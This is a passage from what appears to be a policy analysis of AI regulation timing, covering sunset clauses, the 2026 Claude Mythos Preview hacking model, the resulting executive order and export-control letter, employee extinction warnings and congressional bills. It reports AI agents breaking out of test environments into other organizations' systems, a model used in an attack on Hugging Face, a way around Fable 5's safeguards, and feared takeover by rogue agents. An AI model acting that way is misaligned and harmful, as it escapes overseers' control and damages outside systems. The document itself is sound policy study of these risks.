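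California has gone partway toward rules that take effect at a threshold. The July 2025 version of SB 53, as described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, required developers to set capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeded them. The public would learn when a model had crossed a threshold, but the developer would still choose where to set it.

Legislators can move a threshold as well. The EU postponed its high-risk duties six days before they would have begun, and an expensive AI restriction would attract at least as much lobbying. But the postponement took a public proposal and 250 days, whereas a company can revise its policy in an afternoon. Legislators could make a threshold harder to abandon by having an outside body measure the models and by keeping the old threshold for any model that has already passed it.

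### Rules that switch themselves off

A sunset clause does the opposite of a trigger. It ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunset clauses because statutes tend to stay in force even when they work badly. Companies build their businesses around a law, and some come to depend on it. California's fire-safety rule for furniture fabric, for example, became in effect a national standard before people understood the health harms of the flame retardants that manufacturers used to meet it. A sunset clause shifts the burden of proof from a rule's critics to its supporters, who must show that it works.

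They would pair this with a "sunrise clause", which delays a law until a condition is met, such as an agency having the experts to enforce it. This works like Skladany's trigger, except that it waits for the regulator to be ready instead of for the danger to appear. It would avoid the EU's mistake of setting a start date before the technical standards existed. For a sudden danger it could backfire, because a government that never hired the experts would never have to enforce the law. A safer version would start basic duties, such as incident reporting, whether or not the condition had been met.

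Dickinson and Frazier doubt that legislatures will do any of this well and would rather rely mainly on courts, which apply old principles such as negligence to new facts. They accept that courts are sometimes slow but think slowness can be better than locking in a mistake. Relying on courts is reasonable for defamation or a faulty product, where a court can compensate the victim, but it is a poor answer to a catastrophe, since a lawsuit generally starts after the damage and the company may not have enough money to pay for it.

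The main objection to a sunset clause is that the rule may lapse just when people need it. Suppose a rule lasts three years and the legislature takes six months after each expiry to renew it. The rule is then not in force for 6 months out of every 42, so a danger equally likely to come at any time has a 14% chance of arriving during a gap. Renewal may be hardest after a quiet period, because legislators will struggle to tell whether the rule prevented a disaster or was useless.

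Lawmakers can keep most of the benefit and reduce the risk by extending a rule automatically until the legislature votes on it, or by letting the expensive duties expire while reporting continues, so that they have some evidence to judge the rule by.

If a law has both a trigger and a sunset clause, the sunset period should start on the day the trigger fires. Suppose Congress passed such a law in 2027, set it to expire five years from enactment, and the danger appeared in 2033. The law would have expired without ever applying, and Congress would have to draft a new one.

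## Claude Mythos Preview and the White House response

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had built a model so good at hacking that the company would not sell it to the public. The United States had no rule that would take effect when a model reached that level of ability, so the government had to respond with its existing powers. The president signed an executive order 56 days after the announcement, and agencies then had 60 more days to design a testing framework. The case is a good test of the claim that governments act quickly once evidence of danger appears.

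### What Anthropic announced

On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Human reviewers had missed some of these flaws for decades. Anthropic attributed this ability to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, which suggests that other AI developers will reach the same level as their models get better at writing software.

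The same skill helps attackers and defenders. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, so it wanted defenders to use them first. Project Glasswing gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

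Early access to a model can give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get a comparable one. If the maker of an operating system finds a flaw in May and its users install the repair in June, an attacker who gets a comparable model in July can no longer use that flaw against them. A hospital that never installs the repair gets no benefit, and attackers may learn about the flaw from the repair itself. Anthropic decided largely by itself who would get early access.

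Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to sell models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output. It planned to test those safeguards first on a less capable model.

### How sudden the jump was

Some skeptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. On June 11, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It looked separately at two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw, and developing an exploit, which uses the flaw to make a program do something it should not.

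For exploits, Epoch AI combined scores from about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The skeptics had some excuse for underestimating Mythos Preview. Several early comparisons used an unfinished version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. Others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. A government that had tested only the unfinished version would have made the same mistake.

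The seven-month figure has weaknesses. Much of the lead comes from four sets of tests, one of which Anthropic created. Many of the scores come from the developers, and Epoch AI had to read others off published charts. But the index may also understate the jump. In one simulated network that AISI built, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it. Epoch AI had to leave this result out because AISI had not published an average score.

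The evidence on finding flaws is less clear, because no public benchmark was still hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 organizations recorded. The total was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But these organizations had also started spending much more on the search, partly with free credits from Anthropic, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

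The partners' reports were mostly enthusiastic. Mozilla, for example, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, although companies that receive free credits are not neutral judges. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked open-source software, were less impressed. They had reportedly used several AI scanners before, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw, along with four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably comes from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. That saves people a lot of checking, but it is a smaller advance than the model's progress in exploits.

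People who followed the field closely had some warning. AISI tested the model and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called it a step up at a time when performance "was already rapidly improving". According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had been a notable jump in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview was roughly on trend for its size and date, but that developers' renewed ability to build larger models broke the trend.

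The start of the warning interval is therefore open to dispute. If Opus 4.6 was convincing evidence, the executive order took about four months instead of eight weeks. Eight weeks is fairer to the government, because the developer of Opus 4.6 did not hold the model back in February.

### From the announcement to the framework

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts it | 0 |
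| Late April | White House cyber officials meet technology companies | About 3 weeks |
| Late May | White House calls off the signing of an order | About 7 weeks |
| June 2 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | 56 |
| June 9 | Anthropic puts a model of the same class on general sale | 63 |
| June 12 | Commerce Department restricts that model | 66 |
| June 30 | Commerce Department lifts the restrictions | 84 |
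| August 1 | Deadline for the testing framework | 116 |
| September 10 | Framework still unpublished | 156 |

The Trump administration had previously taken a hands-off approach to AI. Mythos was part of the reason it changed course, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that by early May, officials had met with companies and trade groups and were discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models that governments use.

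An order was nearly ready in late May, and the White House had invited AI executives to the signing before abruptly postponing it, as Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. President Trump worried that the order would weaken American companies' lead over China, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

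The signed order was nearly identical to the May draft except for the length of the government's review. The lobbying firm BGR notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The final order allows up to 30. The postponement delayed signing by at most about two weeks and reduced the maximum time the government has to test each new model by 60 days.

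The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well models can hack, set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify as covered. A developer that takes part in the framework lets the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and works with the government to choose those partners.

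Other parts of the order deal with defense. Agencies had 30 days to start improving the security of the government's own systems and to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. They also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. Project Glasswing had concentrated on organizations that build or maintain critical software, so these tools could help institutions that only use it.

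On August 3, a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, explains that the government classified the benchmarks and thresholds, while the framework was unclassified but unpublished. The government planned to give the details only to participating companies, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). On September 10, 40 days after the deadline, the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

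Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, but this reasoning doesn't apply to the rest of the framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check, and that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It recommends bringing in independent research centers that already work for the government. That would take more time and money, but it might reveal a badly set threshold before a dangerous model fell below it.

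The secrecy also makes the response time hard to measure. Outsiders do not know when, or whether, any company began to use the framework, so the 116 days are a minimum.

Epoch AI's estimate gives a rough idea of how much the jump mattered. By that estimate, Mythos Preview came seven months ahead of trend, so a model that good at exploits would otherwise have appeared in about November. If officials had started the same 116 days of work in April just from watching the trend, the framework would have been ready three months before the model. Instead, it came almost four months after. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, the model would have been due in early July, and the framework would have been a few weeks late even without the jump.

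### What the order does not let the government do

The order's threshold resembles the capability triggers that Skladany and others propose, and a body outside the company measures it. But when a model crosses the threshold, the developer receives only a request. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. As a result, it does not let the government:

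- make a developer submit a model for testing
- hold up a release until the tests are finished
- block a model that does badly on them
- punish a developer that refuses to take part

The framework also covers only hacking, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet the definition. And because access depends on a planned release to partners, a company has no clear reason to submit a model it keeps for its own research. Even if the framework had been ready in time, it might well have missed the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

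The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the scheme could also fall short if major developers decline to join, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money, and the Treasury had not requested any specifically for the clearinghouse it is supposed to lead.

Still, a voluntary review can accomplish much when companies want to cooperate. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the government access to major new models before and after release. The order could extend that practice to other developers and involve agencies with more expertise in hacking. A voluntary review is most likely to fail when a developer has something to hide or is in a hurry.

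### A binding order by another route

On June 9, a week after the executive order, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud computing business, announced it as the first generally available model of the Mythos class. Fable 5 had safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the same model without some of those safeguards, only to a small group that already had access to Mythos Preview.

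Three days later, the government issued a binding order requiring Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut the models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The order came as a letter from the Commerce Department. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the most likely legal basis as a 2018 law on export controls, which lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a license. The department had often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never sent one this broad, and it published neither the letter nor its reasons.

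Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that the method was narrow, exposed only minor, already known flaws, and gave users nothing they could not get from other public models. By that standard, it said, hardly any company could release a new model. An official quoted in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* instead blamed Anthropic's response to the problem. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, so some observers suspected the administration was singling the company out. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the letter prevented serious harm or was a false alarm.

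The restrictions lasted 18 days. Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, and government researchers tested it. DW reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments.

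One company therefore took on duties like those a safety law would impose, while its competitors did not have to. Anthropic had said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House six weeks later, would come closer to that process, since it provides for hearings and written findings.

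### What the speed proves

The case supports people who would rather wait for evidence before regulating. As Dean Ball had predicted, policymakers did not stay indifferent. An administration that disliked AI regulation changed its policy in eight weeks and found that it already had the power to take a model off the market.

Waiting also made the response more precise. SB 1047 would have covered models based on the computing power and cost of training them, because in 2024 nobody knew which dangerous ability would come first. By 2026 officials knew it was hacking and could base a threshold on tests of hacking ability. A law passed in 2024 would probably have needed revision by then.

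The less favorable reading is that the government moved quickly because it used an executive order, which did not have to pass Congress, and a voluntary framework, which did not have to be enforced. The 116 days therefore mainly reflect the time it took to draft the order and design the tests, and are a poor estimate of how long a binding rule would take. Congress had passed no binding rule for frontier models by early December, eight months after the announcement.

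This reading fits the executive order better. Even a voluntary review was controversial enough for the White House to cancel a signing and cut the review period by two-thirds, and a mandatory one would probably have taken longer.

The export-control letter is harder to dismiss because it was fast and binding. But it was an emergency measure against one company, with no published standard that another developer could follow. It also came three days after the model went on general sale. That was soon enough for a closed model with working safeguards, but would have been too late for an open-weight one.

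Both readings leave out how much of the time came from Anthropic, which kept models of this class off general sale for 63 days after the announcement. The executive order came a week before that period ended, and the framework's deadline fell 53 days after it. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on sale on April 7, the public would have had it for 56 days before the order and 116 days before the deadline, possibly without the safeguards that Fable 5 later had. Winter and Bullock point out that such a release would probably have been legal.

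Anthropic also supplied much of the warning. It told officials and the public what the model could do, when it could have kept using the model in secret. The government's eight weeks began with that announcement, but might not have begun until the first attack if the developer had been more secretive.

Withholding a model also works only until another developer catches up. If open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, as one did in AISI's tests, a freely downloadable rival to Mythos Preview would have appeared in early August, just after the framework's deadline. It would probably take longer, because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend and the four-month figure comes from simpler tasks. Even so, the margin was small, and developers are free to ignore the framework.

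The case is good evidence that a president can react within two months when a developer announces the danger and holds the model back, but much weaker evidence that a legislature can safely wait. Governments have not yet faced the harder case, in which a developer releases a model this capable without warning or lets anyone download it.

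## The September 2026 warnings from AI company employees

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" the technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. The post reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it had warned about hacking, which testers could measure, and the White House responded with an executive order. Nobody could test for human extinction, the subject of the September warnings, and Congress had passed no law in response to them by early December.

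### What the employees claimed

Coxon, 27, had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. In his account, researchers see the dangers but continue because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

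He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners in overseeing its models.

Two current Anthropic employees soon agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at over 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with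 our lives”*, notes that Marks was speaking for himself, not the company.

Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development. He warned that large groups of AI agents might escape human control and seize the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

| Who | What could happen | How likely | When |
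|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | No figure | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Over 10% | Within ten years |
| Marks | Extinction or something similarly bad | No figure | In the next few years |
| Amodei | Rogue agents take over the internet | No figure | In as little as six months |

The headlines tended to merge these claims, but a legislature would need to treat them differently. Only existing powers can help if the danger is six months away, while even a slow Congress could pass and implement a law if it is three or four years away. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, published the morning after Coxon's post, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote that the employees were saying AI was improving faster than they had expected and would soon be able to improve itself, and that nobody was describing an imminent high-level threat. VandeHei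 and Allen also called the warnings vague and impossible to check.

These fears predated the September warnings. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. On the day of Coxon's post, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) was already reporting on bills in the United States and Britain.

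By September, people had more reason to heed the warnings. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organizations' computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their testing while they added safeguards. On September 17, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behavior by its models, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026).

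### A warning without a remedy

Two days after the post, Fortune published Forlini's (2026) criticism of it, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*. Forlini complained that Coxon gave no proof and nothing for regulators to act on. Coxon did not identify a project that someone could shut down, share an email in which a manager ignored a danger, or propose a law. Forlini thought the post was more likely to create anxiety than change.

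Coxon's statements answer part of this. He had told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, so he would have had no emails to share about that. His claim was about where competition would lead, and the evidence for that is the companies' incentives and the behavior of their models. In the post, he also asked researchers at AI companies whether they should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", but Forlini is right that this request to colleagues gives a legislator nothing to vote on.

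Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had been more specific. He wrote that racing toward recursive self-improvement was risky, and he favored both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules that would hold every company to a more careful pace.

The lack of a proposed remedy probably mattered less in Congress than Forlini expected, because members already had plenty of their own. But it let each of them treat the warning as support for whatever they already wanted to do.

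### How lawmakers responded

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that most were Democrats, with a handful of Republicans. One of the Republicans, Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, wanted Congress to hold a special session on AI. Others promoted bills:

- Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had a bill to require a "kill switch" in powerful frontier models. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown.
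- Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had a bill to make the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks, including loss of control.
- Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence altogether.

The sponsors of the kill-switch and testing bills had written them earlier, so they were not reacting to Coxon. Hawley described the testing bill as a modest step. He told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it" (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). In a letter to congressional leaders, Hawley and Blumenthal based their case on the agents that had broken into public websites and systems, which was stronger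 evidence than a prediction about extinction.

Moran asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and wrote that "we need AI to flourish". He was also a sponsor of the kill-switch bill, so he evidently thought prudent policymaking could include new legislation.

Some lawmakers became more skeptical. The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. This member still supported creating a select committee on AI, partly because it would save other committees' staff from having to learn the subject.

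The most important skeptics were in the government. On September 14, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on social media. In another post that day, he argued that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. His point about existing powers has some merit, because the Commerce Department had used an existing law in June to restrict two of Anthropic's models within days. But those powers only help if the government is willing to use them, and a president who considers the danger a hoax is less likely to do so.

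House Speaker Mike Johnson called the fears overstated. He said companies that wanted to slow down should do so without the government telling them to. He ruled out a moratorium on AI development, saying the United States would lose its lead over China. That is a serious objection to the Sanders and Casar bill but a weak one to the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, since a company can have its models tested without stopping work.

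### Four days before the recess

By September 11, the House had only four session days left before a six-week recess and the midterm elections. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI safety before the recess, though he planned a vote on a bill about data centers.

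On September 16, seven House Democrats and three Republicans wrote to the leaders of both parties. In the letter, announced in U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), they called the summer's incidents "warning shots" and pointed out that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. These bills needed floor time, which the House leadership controls, so faster drafting would not have helped. But the bills that mattered most for the danger Coxon described may not have been among them. The FRONTIER Act, for example, was still in committee.

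The Senate was not much closer to a vote. Its majority leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but doubted it would make any progress. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, did not expect a vote, citing the tight schedule and other priorities. A week after Coxon's post, several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch.

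AI companies kept working during the recess. OpenAI told reporters on September 8 that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The training had started on August 28, eleven days before Coxon's post.

### The White House accord

President Trump had called the danger a hoax on September 14. Fifteen days later he signed a safety agreement with six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies with frontier models should have:

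1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that models do not enter outside systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
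4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". It says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. On the same day, Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

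The text is only a page long, but it goes further on outside audits than California or New York law, neither of which requires them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December a White House group called the SI Force told frontier developers to hire their external auditors by December 31. That is a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins. Few firms have the necessary skills yet, so an auditor hired in a hurry may not find much.

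The accord's main weakness is that the information mostly stays with the company, its auditor and its board. None of the four layers includes sending incident reports to the government. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor and a board committee might have taken such warnings more seriously, but if they had not, nobody else would have known.

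The White House produced the accord 21 days after Coxon's post, while the June executive order came 56 days after the Mythos announcement. Neither the accord nor the order needed a vote in Congress.

### After the midterms

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Their majorities begin in January 2027, and Johnson will then no longer decide which bills reach the House floor. Many Democrats had planned for this since September, when they spoke of AI as an issue for the next Congress.

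Members of Congress are also setting up or proposing groups to work on AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, are starting a House caucus on AI safety. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee of both chambers, modeled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. Lieu and Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona have proposed a select committee. Such a committee would build expertise, but some members privately fear that it would clash with existing committees over who handles which bill, a dispute that could take months to settle.

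Hashim and colleagues count three serious new bills on frontier AI in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. One is a revised FRONTIER Act that, unlike the July version, would leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a license before releasing an advanced model.

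The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, which would address the employees' main fear more directly than anything Congress was discussing in September.

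By early December none of these proposals had become law, nor had the kill-switch, testing or superintelligence bills. The House and Senate were still holding hearings, and many AI bills remained in committee.

### Higher priority, same schedule

The alarm seems to have raised the priority of AI safety in Congress. In September, members mostly offered older bills and general calls for action. Three months later, Congress had several detailed bills that would let the government block a model, and AI had become a campaign issue in many places. Sanders promised the superintelligence ban the day after Coxon's post and had a bill ready about two weeks later. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that progressives wanted the ban to be a top priority for Congress and for Democratic presidential candidates.

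It is hard to say how much of this was due to Coxon. On August 24, two weeks before the post, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was already pressing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing AI. He was responding to the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The incidents, the warnings and the election all added to the pressure for regulation, and the incidents were probably the most persuasive to lawmakers who distrust predictions.

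The warnings hardly changed the legislative schedule and did not lead to a special session or a vote on a frontier AI bill before the recess. The new bills would not take effect especially quickly either. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after passage.

The table compares the dates in the warnings with a timetable in which the new Congress passes the SAFE AI Act in six months, which would be quick.

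| Date | The bill | The warnings |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Introduced | |
| March 2027 | In committee | Amodei: earliest date for rogue agents to take over the internet |
| July 2027 | Passes, and emergency orders become possible | |
| January 2029 | Most other measures begin | |
| End of 2029 | In force for about a year | Coxon: end of the decade |

The law would be in force before Coxon's date, but perhaps too late to help. A limit on automated research has to apply while companies are building the dangerous system, some time before anyone is hurt. The law would not help by Amodei's earliest date. Even if Congress passed the bill on its first day in January, only the emergency orders would be available by March.

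Hubinger's figure gives a rough idea of what an 18-month wait might cost. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, it comes to about 1% a year, so the chance of extinction during the wait is

*1 − 0.9^(1.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.6%*

The true risk over the next 18 months should be lower than 1.6% if the danger comes mainly from superintelligence, which does not exist yet. It would be higher if the shortest forecasts are right. Waiting also adds only the part of the risk that the rules would have prevented. But even a small fraction of 1.6% would be a very large risk by the standards of ordinary safety law, so the sponsors should have to explain why each measure needs the full 18 months. Embedding evaluators in a handful of companies, for example, should not take as long as writing safety standards.

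Passing a bill in six months is also optimistic. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump, who opposes new restrictions on AI companies, can veto anything that passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. McDaniel (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026) warned in September that lawmakers might not act quickly even though they are more willing to regulate. Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) thinks the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving Congress, doubts that it will ever seriously regulate an industry that pays for so many campaigns.

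### Lawmaking after a shock

A shock can give legislators a rare chance to pass rules that would otherwise stall. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, observes that the parties now cooperate most often in a crisis. For example, after the COVID pandemic began and a mob attacked the Capitol on January 6, 2021, Congress passed $1.2 trillion in infrastructure spending, a $280 billion bill on semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades.

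These examples are less encouraging for AI regulation than they look. The infrastructure bill passed ten months after the attack on the Capitol and the semiconductor bill almost nineteen months after it, so the crisis did not make either one pass quickly. Both bills also mainly spent money, which is easier to agree on than restricting an industry. The gun law is a better comparison because it imposed restrictions, and Congress passed it a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. But Congress was responding to deaths, and the purpose of an early AI rule is to act before anyone dies.

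The opposite worry is that frightened legislators will write bad rules. Moran's call for prudence and Johnson's remark that Congress should "not smother American innovation" both reflect this. The superintelligence ban is the bill most open to the criticism. Wu describes its target as AI that exceeds human capabilities, but existing models already exceed most people at some tasks, so a court would need a much more exact definition to enforce the ban. A mistake in a law like that could be expensive and hard to undo.

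The worry about haste applies less to the other bills. The testing and kill-switch bills existed before the alarm, and the SAFE AI Act came out as a discussion draft almost three months after it. The delay also had some benefits. If the House had rushed the FRONTIER Act through in September, it would have passed the July version, which left a gap between the state and federal reporting rules.

However, no federal law required companies to report incidents like the summer's that autumn. Congress could have passed a reporting requirement on its own in September and left licensing and limits on automated research for the longer debate. A short reporting bill leaves less room for hasty mistakes, and the reports would have given the new Congress more information than the companies' voluntary disclosures.

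## AI companies that ask to be regulated, and whether the public believes them

Jacob Coxon had already left Anthropic when he published his warning in September 2026, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been asking Congress for binding rules since June. Companies rarely ask the government to take the power to block their products. Lawmakers have to judge how much such a request reveals about the danger, because the company also profits from AI and would compete under whatever rules it gets. They can look for a costly signal, a statement that is more believable because the speaker gives something up by making it.

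### Anthropic's case for binding tests

On June 10, 2026, Anthropic published a proposal for federal law, together with Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei argues that disclosure was the right policy from 2023 to 2025 and that the right policy now is binding tests.

Amodei writes that in the earlier period, Anthropic suspected AI would eventually be able to help make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but did not know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. He says Anthropic had this problem several times with its own safety policy. Rules that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the compliance work, while the policy omitted some of the biggest risks. A statute is harder to rewrite than a company policy. Anthropic therefore supported the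 disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, which Amodei describes as a way to "preserve optionality" and learn more.

He thinks Claude Mythos Preview ended that period by proving that AI models matter to national security. He expects biological risks to follow soon, and perhaps AI systems that escape human control not long after. His model for regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration, which does not let an airliner carry passengers until it has passed safety tests. The proposal has five elements:

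- A qualified third party tests models above a compute threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.
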